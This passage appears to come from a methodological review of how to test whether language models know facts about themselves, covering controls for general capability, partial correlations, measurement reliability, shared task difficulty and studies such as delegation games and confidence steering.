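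Teaching the model a new fact about itself allows a stricter test. Suppose the tester trains one copy of Alder on documents saying that Alder ends its replies to weather questions with a proverb, and trains another copy on the same documents with "Birch" in place of "Alder". Neither set contains examples of such replies. Suppose the first copy then adds a proverb to 45% of its weather replies and the second to 5%. Both sets describe the habit equally clearly, so general reading skill cannot explain the 40-point difference. The tester should leave the model's name out of the system prompt, because the test is partly measuring whether the model can identify itself as Alder without being told.

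Likewise, a model could have perfect knowledge of its own error rates even where little of the behavior is specific to that model, as with exam accuracy.

### When reasoning is part of self-knowledge

General capability is a confound when it raises a test score without affecting what the model knows about itself. But it can also add to that knowledge, because a model that reasons better can work out more about its own limits. Suppose a user asks a model called Alder whether it can multiply two nine-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Alder has no record of its past errors, but it works out that the task needs many intermediate results and that it has nowhere to write them. It concludes that it will probably fail and asks to use a calculator. A weaker model with the same limits might not work this out and might promise a correct answer.

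GPT-3.5's results in *Looking Inward* may be an example. The model predicted its own behavior with only 37.5% accuracy even on the kinds of task it had trained on, and it had particular trouble with properties such as the second character of its reply. The researchers suggest this weakness could explain why more capable models can predict GPT-3.5 better than it predicts itself. A model that cannot identify the second character of a word will fail the test even if it has access to the word it is about to write.

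If a tester compares only models of equal capability, any self-knowledge that comes from reasoning will disappear from the comparison. The tester can instead check whether capability helps more with self-items than with matched items. Here are invented scores for two models:

| | Self-items | Matched items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
| Stronger model | 80% | 63% | 17 points |

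The stronger model scores 10 points higher on matched items, a fair estimate of how much capability helps in general. Its lead on self-items is 25 points, so 15 of those points appear only when the question is about the model itself. Removing everything that rises with capability would remove those 15 points too. If the stronger model had scored 80% on both sets, capability alone could explain its lead. This calculation requires well-matched items and scores not close to 0% or 100%.

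Whether the reasoning should count also depends on the claim. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, Qwen could judge Llama's answers better than Llama could because Qwen knew more of the exam answers. A model can legitimately recognize its own mistakes by knowing the subject, so a test of whether Llama has true beliefs about its errors should let it use that knowledge. Recognizing mistakes this way is not privileged access, because Qwen can do the same.

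### Which control suits which claim?

| Claim | Suitable control | What the tester should not subtract |
|---|---|---|
| The model has true beliefs about itself | Guessing, fixed habits and hints in the prompt | Correct answers that come from general knowledge or reasoning |
| The model applies a fact to itself | The same fact attributed to another subject, or a subject for which it is false | Facts that other assistants share |
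| The model's knowledge is specific to it | The generic-subject question and related models, on items where the models behave differently | Reasoning that helps only with self-items |
| The model has privileged access | The best outside predictor with the same evidence, including a near-copy | Private signals that another model's state can imitate because the two models agree |

A tester can also test specificity by creating a fact that no other model shares. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights and then asked them to report the weights. Reports from models without this training were almost uncorrelated with the weights (.10 and −.01), so models could not work out the answers from common sense. Training might still have taught the models a description of their preferences, which they could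 recall without observing how they decide. Such recall would be specific self-knowledge, but it would not show that the models monitor their own decisions.

A positive result from a probe shows that a network's states contain information about the model, but it does not by itself establish any of the first three claims. As Naphade and colleagues point out about such methods, the model may be unable to use that information in its behavior. Ashuach and colleagues read the states directly and did not ask the models how likely they were to be right. A paired test would have to check whether the models can state that probability and whether they skip the questions they would get wrong.

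## Does the link between stated and enacted self-knowledge survive a control for general capability?

A tester can also give a paired test to many models and check whether those that state facts about themselves more accurately also act on those facts more successfully. A high correlation between the two halves of the test would suggest that they measure the same thing, but this could be general capability, since stronger models reason better in both.

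The tester can control for capability by calculating a partial correlation between the verbal and behavioral scores. The tester first fits one line that predicts the verbal score from a capability score and another that predicts the behavioral score. Each model then has two residuals, which are its actual scores minus the predicted ones. If a model's capability predicts 62% on the verbal half and it scores 68%, its verbal residual is +6 points. The partial correlation is the correlation between the verbal and behavioral residuals across models.

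A formula gives the same answer directly from three ordinary correlations. With V for the verbal half, B for the behavioral half and C for capability:

r(V,B given C) = [r(V,B) − r(V,C) × r(B,C)] / √[(1 − r(V,C)²) × (1 − r(B,C)²)]

If the halves correlate at 0.70 with each other and at 0.80 with capability, the result is:

(0.70 − 0.80 × 0.80) / (1 − 0.80²) = 0.06 / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 between the halves, leaving only 0.06 of the original 0.70 to explain. Because capability leaves 36% of the variance in each half unexplained, dividing the 0.06 by 0.36 puts it on the usual correlation scale.

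With 20 models, the 95% interval around the estimate of 0.17 runs from about −0.31 to 0.58, which is compatible with both no link and a fairly strong one. An estimate of 0.17 would need about 140 models for its interval to exclude zero. With 20 models, the estimate would have to be above about 0.45.

Even a precise estimate of zero correlation after the control would not show that the models lack self-knowledge. A correlation across models depends on differences between them, so self-knowledge that every model had to the same degree would not contribute to it. Controlling for general capability can also remove differences in self-knowledge that arise because some models reason better than others.

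### How measurement error lets capability back in

The formula controls for capability only as well as the tester has measured it. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences in what it is meant to measure. If the capability score has a reliability of 0.8, its correlation with each half falls from 0.80 to 0.80 × √0.8, or about 0.72, while the correlation between the halves stays at 0.70. The formula then gives 0.39 instead of 0.17.

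The table shows the same calculation at other reliabilities. In the middle column, the halves are linked only through capability, so their ordinary correlation is 0.64.

| Reliability of the capability score | Result when the true partial correlation is 0 | Result when it is 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Testing more models makes this problem worse. At a reliability of 0.8, with no true link beyond capability, about 19% of studies with 20 models would find a statistically significant partial correlation, instead of the intended 5%. With 200 models, about 96% would, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the same biased value. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) used simulations of psychological research and found that the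 rate of such false positives can approach 100% when samples are large and reliability is moderate.

It seems odd that moderate reliability is worse than low reliability. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace this to an assumption that the predictor and the confounder are equally reliable. In their nutrition example, researchers test whether energy intake predicts blood pressure after controlling for sodium intake. If people report both intakes very badly, reported energy intake hardly correlates with blood pressure, so little false association remains. But if only the sodium reports are bad, the false association grows steadily as they get worse. The same problem arises when a tester measures both halves of the pair accurately but measures capability poorly.

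A tester who knows the reliability of the capability measure can correct for its measurement error by dividing each correlation with capability by the square root of that reliability. In the example, 0.72 / 0.89 restores the correlation to about 0.80, and the formula then gives 0.17. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which use several measures of each quantity to estimate it separately from the measurement error, but twenty language models would rarely be enough to fit one well.

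The correction requires the squared correlation between the exam score and the broad capability that affects both halves of the test, so an exam that correlates at 0.9 with that capability has an effective reliability of 0.81. A reliability calculated from the exam alone can overstate this. For a long exam it would be close to 1, because models would rank almost the same way on a fresh set of questions from the same exam.

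Saturated benchmarks, on which most models score near the maximum, have lower reliability because the models' true scores differ little. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and differences in prompt format and faulty questions add error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reliability is 100/104, or 0.96. Among the strongest models, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the same error reduces it to 4/8, or 0.5. The narrower range would also change the other correlations, so the table gives only a rough idea of the effect.

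Saturation also makes the relationship that the tester fits with a straight line nonlinear. As capability rises, exam scores may level off at 90% while scores on the paired test keep rising. The strongest models will then lie above both fitted lines, and their residuals will correlate even if capability fully explains both scores. The tester should plot the scores before using the formula, and choose an exam on which the tested models still differ.

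### Which capability score should the tester use?

A single exam such as MMLU is convenient because many developers report scores on it, but it tests academic knowledge, and neither half of the French task needs much of that. A composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which averages out the peculiarities of each one. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of about 5,000 models in which one factor explained 79% of the variance in scores across six benchmarks. The remaining 21% could include skills that both halves of a paired test require, such as comparing dates or following a condition.

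Scores on those skills would be a more specific control. Arda and colleagues illustrate how much this choice can matter, although they study ordinary skills rather than self-knowledge. They used 3,811 models' answers to 9,523 questions from five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction-following. A language model listed the skills each question required, and the researchers grouped these into 100 skills, such as using the quadratic formula. Their method, SkillEval, then estimated each model's mastery of each skill.

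If these estimates measure specific skills, a model with a higher estimate for a skill should do better on new questions that require it. But strong models do better on nearly everything. To account for this, the researchers calculated partial correlations across models between estimated mastery of a skill and accuracy on new questions requiring it, for the 41 skills with at least ten such questions. They repeated the calculation after shuffling which questions belonged to which skill within each benchmark.

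| What they controlled for | Average partial correlation | Average with shuffled questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the 5 benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.021 | not given |

The partial correlation of 0.35 after controlling for overall accuracy mainly reflected differences in how well models did on whole benchmarks rather than specific skills, because most of it remained when the questions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the skills. Controlling for the five benchmark scores removed that part. The gap between the real and shuffled results stayed about the same, at 0.13 before this control and 0.155 after it, which suggests that SkillEval detects something more specific than benchmark performance.

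The third result is harder to interpret. Arda and colleagues conclude that their skill estimates overlap substantially with subtask accuracy, so the finest control may have removed the skills too. A test of self-knowledge could have the same problem if it controls for a score that already depends on self-knowledge, such as how well a model predicts its own errors.

To adapt the shuffled comparison to a paired test, the tester pairs the verbal score for one self-fact, such as the training cutoff, with the behavioral score for another, such as how often the model makes multiplication errors. If mismatched halves have a partial correlation of 0.22 and matched halves have one of 0.35, only about 0.13 is specific to knowing and using the same fact. The other 0.22 might come from capability that the control missed or from a general tendency of some models to know more about themselves, and the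 comparison cannot distinguish between the two.

Arda and colleagues could control for 38 subtask scores because they had thousands of models. With 20 models, a regression on 38 scores would fit both halves of the test perfectly and leave no residuals to correlate. Even five scores would noticeably widen the interval around the correlation. The tester should choose one or two scores in advance, since trying many and reporting the most favorable result would be misleading.

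The best single control score for a paired test is probably accuracy on its own matched items. The almanac question about a press date requires the same recall and comparison of dates as the question about a training cutoff. A behavioral version could ask the model to reply in French if the almanac went to press before 2026. Using the average score on these two items as the control can remove the whole apparent link between the halves of the self-knowledge test, even if it is only a modest improvement on another control. For example, if the halves correlate at 0.70, their partial correlation falls from 0.17 to −0.08 when the control's correlation with each half rises from 0.80 to 0.85.

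### Related models and shared training

The intervals above treat every model as an independent observation, but models from one developer often share training text, methods and staff. If 20 models belong to eight families and the models in each family are nearly alike, the sample contains little more information than eight independent models would. The interval around 0.17 would then run from about −0.67 to 0.82.

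Similarities among models in the same family can also create a correlation. If one developer trains all five of its models to mention their cutoff whenever a user asks about recent news, those five may score higher than their capability predicts in both halves of the test. They could make the partial correlation look strong even if the halves were unrelated among all the other models. The tester can check for this by repeating the calculation with each family left out in turn, and again with each family replaced by its average. Comparing models only within a family removes the effect of what they share, but those models may differ mainly in size, so capability could again explain the correlation.

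SkillEval shows that a pattern across a large pool of models need not hold within every model family. Arda and colleagues searched separately in the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and Phi families for pairs of skills where most models that had mastered one had also mastered the other, but not the reverse. For any two families, only 9% to 31% of the pairs found in at least one of them appeared in both.

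Post-training, which teaches a model to act as an assistant after its main training on text, is a second shared cause. Arda and colleagues compared 81 models with versions that developers had further trained to follow instructions. Estimated mastery of skills from the instruction-following benchmark rose by an average of 0.126 on a scale from 0 to 1, while mastery of mathematics and science skills barely changed or fell slightly in most model families. These comparisons do not prove that the training caused the differences, but a capability score based on mathematics and science would miss most of them. Such training can also raise awareness scores.

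Developers can also train models on the two halves of the test separately. Suppose one developer trains its models to say that they make mistakes in long multiplications, and also trains them to use a calculator for multiplication. Another developer does neither. The first developer's models will do better on both halves than equally capable models from the second, but what they say about their mistakes may have no effect on whether they use the calculator.

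Researchers could avoid this problem by teaching one copy of a model about its errors, without any examples of calculator use, and checking whether it then uses the calculator more often than an untaught copy. Measuring how much post-training each model received would not solve the problem, because the content of the training matters more than the amount.

### Do self-descriptions track behavior across 25 models?

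The largest study of this kind described here found almost no ordinary correlation between models' self-reports and their behavior, which leaves little for general capability to explain. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, published in June 2026, covers models from 17 developers. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behavior typical of AI assistants, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each model answered every item 30 times in fresh conversations.

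Contreras grouped 100 of the items into five traits, collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user requests, and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 replies on the same traits. This comparison is looser than a paired test because the requests did not require models to use a fact about themselves, but it does test whether models that describe themselves differently also behave differently.

The average correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings was 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings does not explain a result this low, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations as high as 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

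| Trait | Correlation with human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation corrected for unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

The result for guardedness is the most informative. People saw consistent differences in how cautious the models were, and their ratings correlated at 0.63 with those of three language-model judges. Yet the models' descriptions of their own caution matched neither set of ratings.

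Verbosity is a possible exception, but the interval around its estimate of 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not clearly write more words (a correlation of 0.12). The trait also depended heavily on OpenAI's four models. When Contreras left them out, the grouping of the verbosity items changed substantially.

Controlling for capability can strengthen the link between stated and enacted self-knowledge as well as weaken it. A correlation near zero could still hide a link if capability pushed the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose stronger models describe themselves as more cautious but behave less cautiously, so that capability correlates at +0.40 with stated caution and −0.40 with enacted caution. Controlling for capability would then turn a correlation of 0.09 between the two into a partial correlation of 0.30.

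Contreras found a change in this direction when he controlled for reply length, formatting and use of exclamation marks. For responsiveness, the correlation between self-descriptions and human ratings rose from 0.18 to 0.30 but was still not statistically significant. The correlation with ratings from language-model judges rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

The difference between people and judges matters whenever a language model scores the behavioral half of a paired test. On responsiveness, a tester would have found a substantial link using only the judges' scores, but little link using people's. Similar post-training may have given the judges and the tested models the same idea of how a responsive assistant behaves. The difference is only suggestive, because it was barely significant (p = 0.042) and Contreras did not correct for comparing several traits.

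The verbal half was also less stable than its high internal consistency suggests. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios instead of direct statements, the ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one (an average correlation of −0.07). Controlling for capability cannot fix this dependence on the form of the question.

### Does an imperfect correlation with capability show self-knowledge?

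Some researchers argue that a test measures something distinct from general ability because models of similar ability score differently on it. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 abilities in four areas: metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. It compared the models' overall scores with their scores on GPQA-Diamond, an exam of difficult science questions, and with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies.

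DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B-A22B had nearly the same Arena rating, but the paper reports a difference of 24.2 in their awareness scores. That figure cannot be in points on the main scale, where the highest and lowest of all 18 models differ by only 20.3. A more detailed table, which seems to cover 11 of the 15 abilities, gives them 61.2 and 44.2, a difference of 17 points. The gap is real, but much of it has little to do with self-knowledge. About half comes from social and situational awareness, which include tasks such as planning how to stack blocks and working out what fictional characters believe.

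The researchers also chose this pair because it had the largest gap. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and some of those pairs will have a large gap by chance or because of one unusual skill. A partial correlation would use all the models and would need a second measure of self-knowledge to correlate with the first.

Even a test that measures only capability should correlate imperfectly with other measures of capability. If an awareness test measured only capability with a reliability of 0.6, and the Arena measured the same capability with a reliability of 0.9, noise alone would reduce the correlation between their scores from 1 to √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.73. In real tests, instruction-following, willingness to answer or skill at one kind of puzzle could also reduce the correlation.

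The opposite mistake is also possible, because some of the awareness questions come from the exam used to measure capability. To test whether models know the limits of their knowledge, Li, Xu and colleagues used all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 255 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. A model answers each question and, in a separate conversation, says whether it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if it says yes and its answer was right, or if it says no and its answer was wrong.

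A model that always says yes therefore gets a self-knowledge score equal to its exam accuracy. Suppose a strong model gets 80% of the GPQA questions and 10% of the harder questions right, while a weaker model gets 50% and 5%. If both always say yes, they score 41% and 25% for self-knowledge, although neither has distinguished what it knows from what it doesn't. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know (2026)* notes that, for confidence too, an easy task can make metacognition look good by accident.

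Controlling for GPQA accuracy would remove part of this advantage but leave the part that comes from the harder questions. It would also remove chance successes that the two scores share because they use the same questions. The tester should take the capability score from different questions and measure self-knowledge with a score that does not reward always saying yes, such as the AUC of the model's stated confidence.

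### How often have researchers made this correction?

Few studies still appear to control for capability when comparing self-knowledge with behavior across models. In one that does, *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models 5,000 questions in eight subjects and then set them tasks in which they could proceed alone, use a tool or ask for help. The outcome was the share of tasks in a model's weaker subjects where it went ahead and got the answer wrong. A more accurate model will have fewer such failures even if it never asks for help, so the comparison must control for accuracy.

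Wang's measure of self-knowledge did not predict these failures after controlling for accuracy (partial correlation −0.044, p = 0.557). He concludes that models' partial knowledge of their abilities does not guide their actions. The null result is weak evidence for that conclusion because of how he measured self-knowledge.

Models answered one version of the questions while betting between 1 and 10 points on each answer, and another version without betting. Wang's measure is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions, averaged over subjects. It ignores the size of the bets, so two models could have the same difference even if one bet high only when it was right and the other bet at random. Wang says other checks confirm a real self-knowledge signal in the data, but this measure may mostly reflect how a change of format affects accuracy.

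The sample is also hard to interpret. With 16 observations, a partial correlation of −0.044 would have a p-value of about 0.88. The reported p-value implies roughly 180 observations, so the analysis probably used several from each model. Observations from the same model would not be independent, and five of the 16 models belong to the Llama family.

A stronger study would use bet size as the verbal measure and the choice to ask for help as the behavioral one, and would measure accuracy on separate questions. It would still need many unrelated models to estimate a small link. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses? (2026)* avoids that requirement by calculating the partial correlation across kinds of task within one model.

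## Does a model know its own weaknesses beyond what is hard for every model?

A model that expects to do worse at mathematics than at spelling may know only what is hard for every model. A tester can control for this shared difficulty by comparing kinds of task or individual questions within a single model, using other models only as a baseline for how hard each one is.

In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon applied this control to 27 open and 6 proprietary vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They sorted 12,855 benchmark questions into 13 kinds of task, such as counting objects, reading text and solving math problems that depend on a figure. Before a model answered any of these questions, they showed it a one-sentence definition of one kind of task and two example questions with their images, then asked what percentage of 100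 new questions of that kind it would get right. They averaged its forecasts over three wordings of the request and scored them on the 11 kinds of task whose benchmarks ranked the models reliably.

### Removing shared difficulty, step by step

For each tested model, the calculation has four steps:

1. Average the other open models' accuracy on each kind of task. This average measures shared difficulty.
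2. Fit a line that predicts the tested model's accuracy on each kind from that average. A positive residual marks a kind on which the model is stronger than the other models' results suggest.
3. Fit another line that predicts the model's forecasts from the same average. A positive residual marks a kind on which the model expects to be stronger than those results suggest.
4. Correlate the two sets of residuals across the 11 kinds.

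The score is a partial correlation, as in the comparison across models, but it controls for shared difficulty instead of capability. A model scores zero if its forecasts only follow shared difficulty or are the same for every kind.

A simpler method would subtract the other models' average from both the accuracy and the forecast, then correlate the differences. But these can correlate without any self-knowledge because both contain the same average. On a related set of tasks, Gemma-4-31B would have scored +0.34 with this method if it had given the same forecast for everything.

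Here are five of the 11 kinds for GLM-4.6V-Flash, which Kim and Moon chose as a typical open model. Residuals are in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Accuracy | Other models' average | Accuracy residual | Forecast | Forecast residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding small details in large images | 76% | 66% | +8 | 82% | −4 |
| Reading text | 81% | 72% | +6 | 98% | +13 |
| Counting | 77% | 71% | +3 | 87% | +1 |
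| Expert-level questions | 57% | 58% | −2 | 88% | +1 |
| Visual math | 52% | 57% | −5 | 82% | −6 |

The model correctly predicted a relative strength in reading text and a relative weakness in visual math, but it did not predict its greatest relative strength, finding small details. Across all 11 kinds, the residuals correlate at +0.33, but recalculating from the published figures with text reading excluded gives a correlation of about zero.

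The second control repeats the calculation with the forecasts that other models made about themselves. If all models believe that reading text is easy, this belief will match the residuals of any model that happens to be good at it, but other models' forecasts will match those residuals just as well. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, the other models' forecasts scored −0.16 on average, so a shared belief does not explain the +0.33 for its own forecasts.

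This control is less informative about the average across all models. The models' strengths relative to one another roughly cancel out, so the control's average has to be close to zero.

### Models misjudged even the shared difficulty

One open model rarely gave its forecasts in the required form, which left 26 models to score. Of these, 23 overestimated their accuracy. On average, the 26 models predicted 84% accuracy and reached 72%. Some of the strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12.

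A model can predict its overall accuracy well and still misidentify its weaknesses. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average accuracy of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest accuracy on finding small details, where it scored 94%.

Kim and Moon compared types of task in pairs, giving more weight to pairs with a larger gap in accuracy. Open models forecast lower accuracy on the type they were worse at in 52% of cases, which is close to chance. Ranking the types by the other models' average accuracy would have been right in 94% of cases. When the researchers asked models directly which of two types they would do better on, only 42% of the choices were correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the only proprietary model whose forecasts ranked the types more accurately than the other models' average did (85% compared with 70%), but its direct choices were right only 49% of the time.

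Part of the problem was that the open models were wrong about which tasks are hard. On average, they forecast accuracy 7 points higher on tasks that rely on reasoning, such as visual math, than on tasks that rely on perception, such as counting, but their actual accuracy was 10 points higher on the perception tasks. They did slightly better when asked about "a typical vision-language model" instead of themselves, and those answers identified the kind of task they were worse at in 59% of pairs.

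These models hardly knew even the shared difficulty, so the control had little to remove.

### What can 11 kinds of task show?

After the control, the forecasts of the 26 open models had an average partial correlation of +0.12 with their accuracy (interval −0.03 to +0.28), and the correlation was positive for 14 of them. For other models' forecasts, it was −0.01. The difference of 0.13 has an interval of −0.002 to +0.263, which just includes zero.

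The models had weaknesses of their own. Difficulty shared across models accounted for 44% of the variation in the open models' accuracy, and differences in overall accuracy between models accounted for 36%. The remaining 20% came from individual models doing better or worse on a kind of task than those two factors would predict. These deviations had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, while measurement noise alone would produce about 1.6.

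But 11 kinds are too few to judge a single model. A model with no knowledge of its particular weaknesses would score above +0.3 or below −0.3 about 40% of the time by chance. A score would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so GLM-4.6V-Flash's +0.33 is compatible with no such knowledge.

Averaging over 26 models removes much of this noise. However, the published intervals come from resampling the models while keeping the same 11 kinds of task, so they show how the average might change with other models but not with other kinds of task. The average also depends on the example questions in the prompt, and it fell to between +0.02 and +0.05 with four other sets. The results make strong model-specific knowledge unlikely for open models as a group on these tasks, but they do not rule out a weak form.

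### What does a model learn from its own record?

Kim and Moon next trained three models to predict their own accuracy, using each model's own past results as the correct answers. They divided the tasks into 31 narrower kinds and tested each model only on kinds absent from its training. For comparison, they trained the same models on another model's results.

Training on their own results taught the models their overall accuracy. Before training they overestimated it by 13 to 16 points, and afterwards their forecasts were within about 2 points of it on average. Training instead on another model's results moved the forecasts toward that model's accuracy.

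The training did not reliably teach the models which kinds were hard. The trained models correctly chose the harder of two unfamiliar kinds in 48% to 68% of cases, while choosing by the other models' average was right in 94% to 96%. Training GLM-4.6V-Flash on its own results raised its partial correlation from −0.01 to +0.36. But training it on the results of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, whose relative strengths and weaknesses are largely the opposite of its own, raised the correlation to +0.40, so the first rise is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

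Showing a model its record in the prompt had a similar effect. When the prompt included 15 past answers per kind, each marked right or wrong, the average forecast error fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, it fell only to 19. When the researchers presented another model's record as the model's own, the forecasts moved toward that record too.

### The probability of an answer contains specific information

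Models did produce information about their particular weaknesses once they started answering. For each reply, Kim and Moon took the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens. A reply of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. They averaged this number over five questions of each kind and used the averages in place of the model's forecasts, without telling the model whether its answers were right.

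| Measure, after removing shared difficulty | Average partial correlation |
|---|---|
| Stated forecast before answering | +0.12 |
| Stated confidence right after answering | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions per kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities | −0.01 |

The interval around +0.26 runs from +0.18 to +0.34, and 23 of the 26 open models scored above zero. Reply length did not explain the result. With all the questions, GPT-6 Luna reached +0.78 and GPT-6.1 Terra +0.49, although their stated forecasts scored −0.03 and −0.45. Since each of these scores is based on 11 kinds, only GPT-6 Luna's +0.78 is clearly different from zero on its own.

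Answer probability is specific to the model but, as with the probes, the model neither stated this information nor acted on it. Answer probability was also a poor guide when Kim and Moon used it to decide which kinds of task to hand to a stronger system first. On a scale where random order scores 0 and the best order scores 1, answer probability from five questions scored 0.11, while the other models' average accuracy scored 0.84.

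A first attempt to train Qwen3.5-9B to put this information into words gave unclear results. On degraded images, it learned to predict its particular losses of accuracy from five of its own ungraded answers, but a different model trained to read the same answers predicted them about as well.

### Does confidence in a single question go beyond its difficulty?

The same problem arises with individual questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that a model can be confident on a problem that most models find hard, or unsure on an easy one. A tester can learn about the model's self-knowledge only from cases like these, where its confidence differs from what the problem's general difficulty would suggest.

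Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, removed shared difficulty by comparing two models on the same question. If models know their own weaknesses, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether it can solve the question should be right more often than one that answers "no". Moran and Whiting collected these yes-or-no judgments from 20 models on six benchmarks, and correlated the differences in confidence with the differences in performance. The average correlations were small, for example 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.072 on one of the two mathematical benchmarks.

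Even small correlations can arise without knowledge of individual questions. A model that fails everything and always says it can't answer will seem to know its weaknesses when compared with a better, more confident model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every benchmark except the mathematical one, where it had been 0.072. On that benchmark, it appeared only in pairs that matched a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. The reasoning models often worked through the problem before reporting whether they had succeeded.

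These null results are based on yes-or-no answers, which reflect only a single threshold. A model that answers yes almost every time could still have finer information about its chances of success, and that information might show in its choices.

### Acting on confidence instead of describing it

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) borrows a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximize a team's score by either answering each question itself or passing it to a teammate. The prompt shows 50 earlier questions and whether the teammate got each one right, so the model can estimate the teammate's skill.

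Ackerman tested 17 models on scientific and factual questions, in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Each model first answered the questions alone, then saw them again with a teammate it could pass them to. If a model acts on its own confidence, it should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong the first time.

A model could also delegate the questions it tends to miss just by reading the question. For example, a model might get 30% of long chemistry questions and 70% of short biology questions right, and delegate 70% of the chemistry questions and 30% of the biology questions. Its choices follow its accuracy, but it may only have noticed the topic. Comparing its choices within chemistry helps test this. If it delegates 70% of the chemistry questions it had answered correctly and 70% of those it had missed, the topic explains its choices. If the rates are 47% and 80%, it has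 used something besides the topic.

Ackerman made this kind of comparison with a partial correlation across questions, controlling for topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, for the scientific questions, human-rated difficulty. For models that report token probabilities, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would answer each question correctly, and controlled for its estimate.

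Many models still tended to delegate questions they had missed, but the partial correlation never exceeded 0.3. Whether an answer was right is only a rough measure of confidence, because a model can guess correctly or be confidently wrong. Ackerman also used entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options in the first test. The highest partial correlation was nearly 0.5 when entropy replaced correctness. The models' choices in the game also usually followed entropy more closely than their stated confidence did, and followed surface cues less closely.

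One objection is that the model's next token in the game can be either an answer or the choice to delegate, so the model could output a strong candidate answer without assessing its confidence. Ackerman tested several models in a version where they first chose only whether to answer, and then saw the question again. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

These controls separate an internal signal from visible signs of difficulty, but they do not remove all the difficulty that models share. A question can look ordinary but concern a fact that hardly appears in any training text. A model that delegates this question because it finds no good answer is using an internal signal, but almost every other model would have the same signal. Ackerman did not control for other models' accuracy, so his results are stronger evidence that models use internal confidence than that a model knows its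 own particular weaknesses. Adding other models' accuracy on each question to the regression would test for that knowledge.

The signal also had limited practical value. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of the better teammate, and only on two of the four question sets, by 5.4 and 8.6 points. Models often relied on misleading cues. For example, several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

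Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test, reads that its earlier answer was wrong, and must give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. Because any change to the prompt can alter an answer, the test includes a neutral version in which the model reads only that its earlier response was lost. If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it scores 37.5%, because it gained 30 of the 80 percentage points available.

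Many models scored above zero. Random guessing, choosing implausible options or adding noise could not explain the above-zero scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either multiple-choice set. This test also lacks a comparison with other models. Where most models favor the same wrong answer, an outside model could avoid it as well as the tested model does.

### Changing confidence while the question stays the same

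Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Its confidence in the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. But the difficulty score was the share of 20 further GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so for GPT-4o it measures the model's own average accuracy. The comparison therefore cannot separate questions that are hard for every model from those that are hard for GPT-4o in particular.

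Kumaran and colleagues found a pattern in Gemma 3 27B's activations that distinguished high-confidence from low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push toward low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The questions were the same in every condition, so their difficulty cannot explain the change.

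However, the researchers defined confidence here as the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern may therefore partly represent the decision to abstain, and adding it could change that decision without changing how confident the model is in its answer.

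## Does the behavioral task test self-knowledge or instruction-following?

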